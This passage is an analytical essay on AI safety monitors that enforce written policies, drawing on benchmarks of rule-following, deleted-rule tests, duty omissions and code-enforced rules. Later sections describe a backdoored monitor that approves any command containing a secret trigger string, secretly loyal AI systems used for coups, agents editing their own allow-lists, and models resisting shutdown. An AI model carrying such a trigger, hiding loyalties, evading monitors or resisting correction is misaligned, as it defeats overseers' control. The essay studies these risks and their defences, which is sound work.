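Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a more basic problem. A pupil told to keep adding two does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The earlier numbers fit the pupil's reading of the instruction as well as the teacher's, and the pupil could also misread any further rule about how to interpret it. Wittgenstein thought that people can still follow rules through training and shared custom, without needing a second rule to interpret the first.

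Both problems arise with rule 5 of the firm's policy, which bans software from outside the firm except packages that the project's list of required software already names. Suppose the list names a package for drawing charts, and the agent does one of the following:

- It installs a version of the chart package that came out this morning.
- It installs six other packages that the chart package needs but the list does not name.
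- It adds a new package to the list and installs it a minute later.
- It downloads a script from a website and runs it without installing anything.

The firm's engineers would probably allow the six extra packages, even though they are not named in the exception, because the chart package does not work without them. They would probably object if the agent edited the list, because the agent could then approve its own requests. Running the script carries the same risk as installing an unknown package, although the script is not installed software in the ordinary sense.

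A monitor has to choose an interpretation of the rule in each case, whether or not it has goals, and even if it only returns a probability. If a predictor gives "this command breaks rule 5" a probability of 50%, that may reflect doubt about whether the list names the package, or about whether the exception covers packages that a listed package needs. The director can settle the first doubt by checking the list, but can settle the second only by rewriting the rule.

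### How often models find every broken rule

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply policies they have not seen before. The test contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. A model reads a conversation and one policy, and must list every rule the chatbot broke.

The simplest policies have about 16 rules, and a model can judge each one independently. About half are distractors, rules that relate to the topic of the conversation but that the chatbot did not break. The second set of policies adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. An exception can excuse a chatbot that would otherwise have broken a rule, and a condition can make a rule stricter in certain circumstances. The third set has about 33 rules with the same kind of structure, but they are written in an invented framework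 with fictional concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety policies.

The table shows how often three models identified exactly which rules were broken. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, is an OpenAI model designed to read a policy at the time of use.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
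| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first among models that read the whole policy, because it did best on average when near matches also counted.

An exact match is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it judges all *n* rules correctly with probability *a*ⁿ. If *a* is 96%, the probability is 52% for 16 rules and 31% for 29, close to GPT-5.5's results. This is consistent with the overall error figures that Zhang and colleagues report, which imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of rules both with and without exceptions, and 6% to 9% in the invented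 frameworks. Longer policies could therefore explain most of GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3%, whereas the invented frameworks made individual judgements harder. Exceptions hurt some other models more, such as Grok 4.3, which fell from 52.7% to 19.3%.

A monitor that only has to block a command needs to find just one violation. Small models can do this fairly well. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a monitor with about four billion weights that had an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 88.2 out of 100 on a different test, where it only had to decide whether a case broke any of the supplied policies. The full list of violations still matters when the software explains a refusal to the agent, because an agent that is told about the wrong rule will correct the wrong thing.

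Judging one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's exact matches from 2.0% to 42.3% where there were exceptions. But Zhang and colleagues had already gathered the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule. The small model's main difficulty was apparently working out which rules affect one another, and a director who uses this method would have to do that work in advance. The method also takes about 30 calls to the model instead of one.

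GPT-5.5's mistakes on independent rules often came from matching keywords. For example, it could blame the chatbot for a claim the chatbot had denied or only attributed to someone else. When a rule had an exception, models often reacted to one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and overlooked evidence that it did not apply. The firm's monitor would make the same mistake if it saw a package on the list and missed that the agent had just added it. Letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer made little difference on independent rules but helped considerably with exceptions and invented frameworks.

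Several features of the test could make the models look worse than they are. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and supplied the labels, and experts who checked a sample agreed with the labels in a little over 90% of cases. If 1% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect monitor would match every label on only about 85% of the 16-rule policies and 72% of the 33-rule ones. Nobody has measured how accurately trained people do this task. The models tested are no longer the newest. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, where it could work through a policy in steps, raised its rate of exact matches on policies with exceptions from 33.3% to 41.1% on a smaller set of cases.

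Other features make the models look better. The scores leave out conversations that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5, although a real monitor that refuses gives the director no verdict. Zhang and colleagues also discarded sampled cases that reviewers found ambiguous, and a monitor in use would meet more of these cases from Hart's penumbra.

### What happens when the director deletes a rule

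A tool-like monitor ignores the consequences of its verdict but must follow the policy. Its verdict should change when the director changes the policy in a way that affects the case, and otherwise stay the same. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested small models for both properties.

Researchers took examples that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, changed to that verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply supplied policies, did so only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B's result may overstate how well it applies rules, because it flagged few violations even with the full policy, and a model that calls everything safe would get every changed case right.

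Deleting the rule didn't change the content, so a monitor that still answers "unsafe" must be basing its answer on something other than that rule. Failures this common suggest that training has given the monitor its own standard for harmful content, which it applies in place of the policy, though in a given case it may have misread one of the remaining rules.

Models do not seem to apply that notion without a policy. When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, the models called almost everything safe. Perhaps any list of prohibitions makes a model look for something objectionable, and it then relies on its training to decide what counts as objectionable.

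The firm's monitor could therefore keep blocking outside software after the firm repeals rule 5. The opposite error would be more dangerous. If the firm banned something that looks harmless, such as storing data on an approved server in a particular country, the monitor might allow it because the command doesn't resemble the harms the monitor learned about in training.

Larger models have a similar weakness, at least with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same picture under different policies. Nudity, for example, might be acceptable in medical education but not on a family website. A model earns credit on the main score only when it handles such a change correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8.

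Some of those failures may come from misreading the picture. But Song and colleagues trained a much smaller model on pairs of policies, one allowing a picture and the other blocking it, and it scored 72.1. The small model is unlikely to interpret pictures better than the large ones, so it probably scored higher because it learned to attend to the policy.

### What happens when the rules change places

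Li and colleagues also reversed and shuffled the rules without changing their content. Depending on the model, the verdict stayed the same for 66% to 89% of examples. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the accuracy of another specialised monitor, GuardReasoner-3B, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. The model that reasoned before answering was the most consistent.

One remedy is to train the monitor on freshly selected and shuffled lists of rules, as Li and colleagues did, so that it cannot learn to rely on a rule's position. On a difficult test with shuffled and deleted rules, their monitor was right 72.2% of the time, barely better than the 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B, a model twice its size.

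*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose verdicts cannot depend on the order or number of the rules. It processes the record of the agent's work once, then judges each rule in a separate branch that has no access to the other rules. The largest version, with four billion weights, checks 1,000 rules against a record of about 4,000 tokens in under two seconds.

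The same separation makes exceptions harder to handle. A branch without access to other rules can't take into account an exception written elsewhere in the policy, so someone must first rewrite the policy as self-contained yes-or-no questions. The monitor checks only those questions. If the rewrite leaves out an exception, every verdict on that rule may be wrong in the same way.

### Reading a policy or learning from examples

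OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two models that anyone can download. Each model reads a policy at the time of use, reasons in writing about how the policy applies to the content, and then labels the content, so a director can change the rules by editing the policy.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models received several policies at once and an answer counted as accurate only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, the ordinary gpt-oss model it was made from scored 32.5%, and GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 43.2%. Training a model to read policies evidently helps. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal policy-reading model, scored 52.2%. As with SafePyramid, the scoring is strict, so the larger model's accuracy on a single policy would be higher than 46.3%.

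OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Wittgenstein's argument suggests that this is partly because examples can show how the director's staff apply a rule in cases its wording doesn't settle.

A trained classifier does not read the policy, so deleting a rule has no effect until someone retrains it. Narrow training can also leave it unable to recognise other kinds of misbehaviour, as happened to the monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code. A classifier therefore suits a director who has stable rules and many past decisions to train it on. If the rules change every month, a monitor that reads them is more practical. The director can then write important past decisions into the policy, for example that rule 5 allows any package that a listed package needs.

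OpenAI combines the two methods for its own services, in two stages like those of Claude Code's monitor. Small classifiers flag content that needs a closer look, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against the policy.

A monitor's written explanation does not prove that it applied the director's rule. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented material that does not reflect the supplied policy. Deleting the cited rule and running the monitor again gives better evidence of whether the verdict depended on that rule.

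### Duties that the agent leaves undone

All five of the firm's rules are prohibitions, so a monitor can check them one command at a time. Suppose the firm also requires the agent to delete any temporary copy of customer data before it finishes. No single command breaks this rule, and the agent may still comply as long as it is working, so a monitor can identify a violation only when the task ends.

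Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, ran security tests on programs that coding agents had written and that did what the user asked, then looked for the causes of any failures. When the agent ran on GLM-5.3, 56.9% of runs had a security failure involving an unfulfilled duty, and 30.0% had one involving a forbidden action. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%.

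One agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a program for managing backups. The option worked and the agent did nothing forbidden, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so somebody with an old login cookie could still get in.

The two kinds of failure can overlap. Leaving out the expiry check, for example, could also count as writing insecure code, which a policy might forbid. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified each failure. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the example shows how checking single actions can miss a serious problem.

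Feng and colleagues collected 240 records of agents' work to test whether monitors notice such omissions. Half the records contained unfulfilled duties, nearly three each on average, and half contained none. Claude Opus 4.8 found 49.0% of the unfulfilled duties, the most of any existing model. It flagged 93% of the records that contained unfulfilled duties, but also 21% of those that contained none. No existing model listed the unfulfilled duties exactly right in more than 10% of cases. Three specialised monitors each found at most 5.6% of the unfulfilled duties, probably because their training had focused on forbidden content and actions.

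Five of the general-purpose models found fewer duties when more actions came after the earliest duty arose. They found 43% of the duties on average when at most four actions followed, and 25% when more than 16 did. When five duties were outstanding at once, they found 24%, and none of the models listed all five correctly.

These tests required more than rule-following, because no written policy listed the duties and the models had to infer them from the task. Two experienced engineers who also inferred the duties agreed on the complete list only 82% of the time before discussing their differences. A monitor would probably do better if the director wrote the duties down.

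Feng and colleagues also trained a monitor on 40,000 artificial examples, which raised the share of duties it found to 57.5%. When a working agent first tried to finish a task, they gave it the monitor's list of unfulfilled duties and let it continue. The share of 186 tasks that the agent completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Simply asking the agent to check its work again raised the share to only 8.1%. Most tasks still failed, partly because the agent produced a working program in only about 27% of them.

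Waiting can also cause harm. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious choice, such as logging a problem and waiting for the engineer on call, became harmful because circumstances had changed. A monitor given only the firm's policy and the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices and blocked six of the 24 correct responses, such as stopping a process immediately. A monitor also given information about the current situation caught every harmful choice and blocked no correct response. The researchers built the scenarios to depend on that information, so the result shows that a monitor needs it in such cases but doesn't measure how often they occur.

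A director who imposes duties should therefore run a separate check, with access to the whole record, when the agent tries to finish. For urgent duties, the check has to come earlier, whenever new information makes waiting dangerous.

### Rules written as code

An agent may not follow a rule it has been given. *R2A-Sales* (2026) found that AI sales agents scored close to the maximum on static tests of rule compliance but rarely did their work safely, even when they knew the relevant rule. A monitor adds a second judgement, but it can also misread the rule. When a programmer can state a rule precisely, ordinary software can avoid both problems.

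*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer service agent. A written rule forbids cancelling a booking if the customer has already flown part of it, but the agent may cancel it anyway. If the cancellation function checks the flight record and blocks such cancellations, the agent cannot use the function to make that mistake, whatever its motives and however persuasive the customer is.

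Hong and colleagues studied three benchmarks that state precise requirements and found that code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on what the agent passes to a function. When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke ones that code could have enforced in 20% to 78% of tasks. Code stopped a large class of these violations. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because an agent tries another way when an action is refused, as in Claude Code.

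The 74% applies to specialised agents with a fixed set of functions. A coding agent that can run any command has many ways to delete a file, and code that looks for forbidden commands will miss some of them. It is safer to remove the permissions and access the agent would need. The table shows how the firm might do this for its five rules and what would still require judgement.

| Rule | What code can enforce | What still requires judgement |
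|---|---|---|
| 1. No irreversible loss of data | Copy data automatically before any deletion or change | Whether the data are worth keeping |
| 2. Nothing leaves the firm | Allow connections only to listed addresses | Whether a message to a listed address gives away a secret |
| 3. No unauthorised access keys | Issue a temporary key that works only for the task | Whether the employee meant the agent to use a key it found |
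| 4. No tampering with controls | Give the agent no permission to change them | Very little |
| 5. No unlisted outside software | Allow only listed packages, and keep the agent from editing the list | Whether a downloaded script counts as software |

Code can guarantee only what the programmer wrote, and only if the agent can't get around it. Bollards across the park gate enforce a ban on vehicles without exception, so they also keep out ambulances. Whoever programs the package installer must interpret rule 5 to decide whether to allow packages that a listed package needs. But they make this decision once, where colleagues can inspect and test it, and the software then applies it the same way every time.

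Many rules depend on meaning that code cannot easily capture. A program can check who issued an instruction, but it cannot tell whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include branches that colleagues share. It can block a file marked confidential, but it cannot reliably recognise a confidential plan that the agent has paraphrased. Requirements are also often missing or too vague to code. Of the 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no requirements and 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

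### Letting a model find the facts and code apply the rule

A director can divide the work between a model and a program. The model answers factual questions, such as "Does this command send data to another computer?" and "Does that computer belong to the firm?" The program then applies the rule and its exceptions to the answers. The model still has to interpret language, but it cannot waive rule 2 just because a phrase in the command resembles an exception.

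*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) applied this idea to images. When a model compared unrelated images directly with safety regulations, it wrongly reported violations 12.1% of the time. For the regulation on dangerous organisations and individuals, the rate was 52.8%. Breaking each regulation into neutral factual questions lowered the overall rate to 2.0%, although the rate for violent and graphic content rose slightly. Like the deleted-rule test, this suggests that showing a model a prohibition can lead it to report violations that are not there, and that neutral questions, which don't imply a violation, make this less likely.

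When a model applies a rule by answering factual questions, one wrong answer can produce a wrong verdict. If a rule depends on five facts, and the model gets each right 97% of the time independently, it gets all five right only about 86% of the time. More detailed questions can therefore make the verdict easier to inspect without making it more accurate. The questions can also leave out something that matters, as a written exception can.

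The program also needs a way to handle cases the facts do not settle. The monitor built by Pitis and colleagues can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", but it gives the last answer both when a rule is irrelevant and when the record contains too little evidence to judge. The firm needs to treat these cases differently. Rule 5 needs no attention if the agent has installed nothing, but if the agent has run a script whose contents are missing from the record, somebody should look at the script. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the rule applies, so the software can ignore irrelevant rules and refer undecided cases to a person.

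## Whose rules the monitor enforces

A monitor that applies written rules faithfully is useful to whoever writes them, including people who write bad ones. This leads to an objection to monitors without goals:

1. A monitor's policy and threshold determine what it stops.
2. The director chooses both.
3. A monitor without goals of its own has no grounds for refusing a bad policy.
4. Its protection is therefore only as good as its director's aims.

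### Changing one rule

Suppose the firm's managers replace rule 5, which restricts outside software, with "Flag any employee who reports wrongdoing". The monitor already receives each employee's request along with the agent's commands. An accountant asks the agent to collect invoices showing that the firm billed a hospital twice, and mentions that they are for the regulator. Under the new rule, the monitor returns "violation", and the software alerts the managers. Nobody has to retrain the model, because a model like gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy it receives.

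The more accurate this monitor is, the more harm it does. Suppose 20 of the firm's 10,000 employees use the agent to prepare a report of wrongdoing. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor exposes 18 of them and also flags about 100 employees who reported nothing. When the monitor wrongly stopped a harmless command, the firm lost work, but here a false alarm harms the wrongly suspected employees. If the managers ignore that harm, they will set *F*, the harm from a false alarm, close to zero. The threshold *F*/(*F* + *M*) then also falls close to zero, so they will want to flag people on the slightest suspicion.

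Some monitors might fail to enforce the new rule. Models often keep applying their own standard of harmful content when a director changes the policy, and an employee's report of fraud doesn't resemble the harms they learned about in training. But such a monitor might equally fail to enforce a rule that protects whistleblowers, so employees cannot rely on it.

The argument's conclusion also needs correcting, because even well-meaning directors can write rules that fail to protect people. The original rule 2 forbids sending the firm's data outside and makes no exception for regulators, so the monitor would still stop the agent from sending the invoices. The policy's writers may have been thinking only of theft. Dishonest managers also want to keep their customer records safe, so their interests partly match their customers'. How well a monitor protects people depends on the director's foresight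 and on how far the director's interests match theirs. A more honest monitor would not remove this dependence, and the safety argument for Scientist AI leaves out deliberate misuse.

### Where a director can shape the result

The written rules are only one of the director's choices. The table shows how the firm could weaken its monitor at five points.

| Choice | Protective setting | Weaker setting |
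|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Losses to customers count | Only losses to the firm count |
| Threshold | Stop a command at a 1% risk | Stop it at a 50% risk |
| What the monitor is shown | Every agent's commands | Nothing from the managers' own agents |
| Who receives alerts | The security team and an outside auditor | The manager who gave the order |
| Who can switch it off | Two people from different departments, acting together | That manager alone |

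Only the definition of harm would normally appear in the policy. The firm could publish its five rules and keep them unchanged while altering everything else in the table. Outsiders can detect a higher threshold by planting known violations and measuring the miss rate. To find out whether some agents escape monitoring, they have to plant violations in those agents' work too. They also have to wait to see whether anyone responds to the alerts.

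Directors can also steer a model through instructions that its users never see. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that Elon Musk alters the prompts of the chatbot Grok to make it promote political views that Musk likes. Grok is not a monitor, but the same method would work on any monitor that gets its policy from a prompt.

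A director can weaken a monitor without bad intent, because false alarms cost money to check. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, moving from the low to the high threshold cuts the time spent checking alarms from about 84 hours a day to nine. At $60 an hour, this saves $4,500 a day but lets two more harmful actions through.

Suppose each of those actions does $5,000 of damage, but $4,000 of that falls on customers who never learn the cause. The company loses $2,000 a day and saves $4,500, so it raises the threshold, even though the total damage, including customers' losses, is $10,000 a day. If the law made the company pay for its customers' losses, the company would have a reason to keep the lower threshold.

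Raising a threshold is not always a bad sign, since a small team of reviewers may catch more when it has fewer alarms to check. A monitor that seldom interrupts honest work may also last longer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that when rules greatly reduce productivity, they are harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove.

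### AI systems loyal to one leader

A bad director can do far more damage with a government or an army than with a company's servers. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought argues that a leader who replaced such people with loyal AI systems could seize power with little human support.

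Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine three ways in which institutions might come to use such systems:

- An AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity.
- An army under pressure to keep up with a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict.
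- A popular president orders the executive branch to use AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow it.

In the first two stories, the company's managers want faster work and the army wants to be ready for war. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the institution adopts the system. The army's mistake is also easy to make when writing a monitor's policy. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the monitor may follow whichever one the latest instruction emphasises.

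Forethought recommends that AI companies guard against coups by monitoring their models for attempts to help with one and reviewing logs afterwards, because a single request may look harmless. For example, a request might involve lobbying, which is legal, or looking for weaknesses in a computer system, which is the first step in repairing them. But a leader who controls the monitor could use the same logs to find disloyal officials.

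Davidson said on AXRP that if 10% of the AI systems in an army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, a coup could succeed. A monitor that gives no verdict when the law is in dispute therefore in effect favors whoever acts first, because it does nothing to stop them.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence, and that institutions use widely. Davidson estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". When asked to explain it, Davidson suggested two uncertain steps, each with a probability of perhaps 40%, which would give 16%. The case for taking the risk seriously rests less on this estimate than on the history of coups, in which ordinary people's refusal to cooperate has often mattered.

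### Secret loyalties

People can object to an AI system that openly obeys one leader, but a system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought describes how a chief executive might replace staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and an army might eventually buy the compromised systems.

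Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expected both to become easier to hide as AI did more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would see what was happening.

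A secretly loyal monitor could be quite simple. Suppose somebody trains the firm's monitor to approve any command that contains a particular string of 12 random letters. There are about 95 million billion such strings. If a tester plants a million violations, each with a different random string, the chance that one of them is the right string is about one in 95 billion. The monitor could therefore get a perfect score in the test and still let through every command from the person who knows the string.

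Training that avoids accidental goals does not protect against a loyalty that somebody put in on purpose. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model's internal activity, the training data and, ideally, the training code and its history of changes. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code. Developers can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights straight after training and store it in several safe places. If a later fingerprint differs, somebody has altered the model, but a matching one does not rule out a loyalty that was already there when the first was computed.

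### A monitor that obeys the law

An obedient monitor serves its director's aims, good or bad. One response is to build a monitor that refuses unlawful orders, but such a monitor has a commitment that its director cannot simply withdraw, so it no longer seems to be a mere tool.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws. They reason that people use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, so agents as competent as human experts will be able to do the same. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say governments should verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving them government power.

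O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating AI agents as "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not the full rights of legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a partial parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

Many countries protect employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to a regulator. In such a country, a law-following monitor should refuse to apply the rule against whistleblowers. It would still be a tool if it returned "this rule is unlawful" whatever the consequences, because the rule's wording and the law are part of its evidence. If it instead sent the invoices to the regulator to get the firm punished, it would be steering towards an outcome and would no longer be only a tool.

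A monitor can thus have a fixed limit on what it will do without having the kind of goal that worries people about agents. But with such a limit, it is no longer fully obedient to the firm. The legislature, and the developer who decides how the monitor interprets the law, in effect direct it too.

That solution has several drawbacks. The law is often unclear, even on basic matters. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force. Davidson suggested that an AI system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who joined a coup could make the AI join it too.

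False alarms are a problem here too. If one rule in 1,000 is unlawful, a monitor that rejects 90% of unlawful rules and 1% of lawful ones would reject about 11 lawful rules for every unlawful one. A company could tolerate these mistakes by sending each rejected rule to a lawyer, but an army in battle may not have time to do that.

The law itself can also be the problem. If a legislature makes it a crime to criticise the government, a law-following monitor may help to enforce the ban. People have also sometimes improved their government by breaking the law, and Filan gave the American colonies' separation from Britain as an example. Davidson agreed that strict obedience could lock in too much. An automated army would need some rule for what to do if, say, California declared independence, and its designers might decide this without meaning to.

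The opposite problem is harmful conduct that no law forbids. Forethought gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, which may be legal and would need a separate ban. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable". Requiring only that government AI not help undermine the constitutional order would avoid many disputes over minor laws, but someone would still have to decide what counts as undermining it.

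### Putting human control first

Microsoft puts more weight on obedience. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The code's "single overriding objective" is that people keep meaningful control of AI (Tilo, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, 2026). The models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). An agent that got round a restriction to finish its task would therefore have failed.

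The code does not require models to obey every order. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that it forbids them to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or to carry out offensive cyber operations. A model can keep to such a ban and still accept shutdown, much as a conscientious objector may refuse to fight without resisting arrest. The director can replace the model but cannot make it do the forbidden work in the meantime. Finding a replacement takes time and may require help from other people, who then have a chance to object.

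Microsoft's priorities make sense if the main danger comes from the model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the break-in at Hugging Face was "a warning shot". If a model could resist shutdown whenever it judged an order unlawful, one legal mistake by the model would be enough to put it beyond control, and a model with a hidden aim could use the law as an excuse.

If the danger comes from the director, accepting correction is also a weakness, because whoever controls the training can remove the model's limits. "Human control" does not specify which humans should have it, so it could include a chief executive planning a coup. Microsoft describes the code as working alongside other measures, including monitoring and controls on how people use its models, but someone must direct those measures too. Microsoft has not yet used the draft code in training. After a six-week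 public consultation, it planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

### Dividing the director's powers

Another way out of the dilemma is to leave the monitor obedient and limit what any one person can tell it to do. The firm could publish its policy to all staff and require the security team, an employee representative and an outside auditor to digitally sign every change. The software that loads the policy would check for all three signatures. The monitor would remain a tool, because it would never have to judge whether a rule was legitimate.

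Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance of approving the rule against whistleblowers. If they decide independently, the rule passes less than 1% of the time. If the chief executive chooses all three and can dismiss them, they may all give the same answer, which would raise the chance back to about 20%.

Extra approvals also slow down good changes. If each approver has a 90% chance of responding within an hour when the firm discovers a new kind of attack, all three do so only 73% of the time. The firm can reduce the delay by requiring fewer approvals for some decisions. Any one of the three could stop an agent or add a temporary ban, while removing a rule, raising the threshold or switching off the monitor would need all three.

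Forethought recommends a similar division of power for armies. Orders to military AI should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto, so that no one person controls enough systems for a coup. Armies should also use AI from more than one company. Davidson told AXRP that one company's system could control a robot while another's could shut it down, and that the two systems could check each other for secret loyalties.

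Using one company's model to check another's is more likely to catch a planted loyalty than an ordinary mistake, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A loyalty to one company's chief executive would not normally appear in a rival's model, since someone would have to put it there. The protection fails if the same intruder or government can tamper with both models.

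Government use is a harder problem because much of it is secret. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so they cannot check what governments do with their models. US forces have reportedly used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran. Those cases do not show AI enforcing censorship or watching a government's critics, but Forethought warns that cheap data processing could let a government prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale. A recent conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War has drawn Congress's attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

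Forethought proposes keeping comprehensive logs of the US government's use of AI and treating them as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the ones that supervise intelligence surveillance. National security officials would have more freedom to report abuses to Congress. These measures would change only who receives the monitor's verdicts, sending them to people the head of the agency does not control.

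Forethought acknowledges that the proposals have drawbacks. Safeguards can slow a government's adoption of AI, which matters if a hostile country is adopting it faster. Publishing the rules in full could also reveal military secrets or help attackers. For sensitive systems, Forethought therefore suggests showing the complete rules to several independent bodies and publishing a redacted version. Those bodies would also need to see the threshold, the monitor's inputs and the list of people who receive alerts, because the rules alone do not reveal them.

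A determined leader might still abolish the safeguards, and how difficult that would be depends on where the rules are written. A company can adopt or drop an internal policy quickly, whereas a law is harder to pass or repeal. A government also cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own. According to Forethought, the only US rules specifically for autonomous weapons are in a defence department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time.
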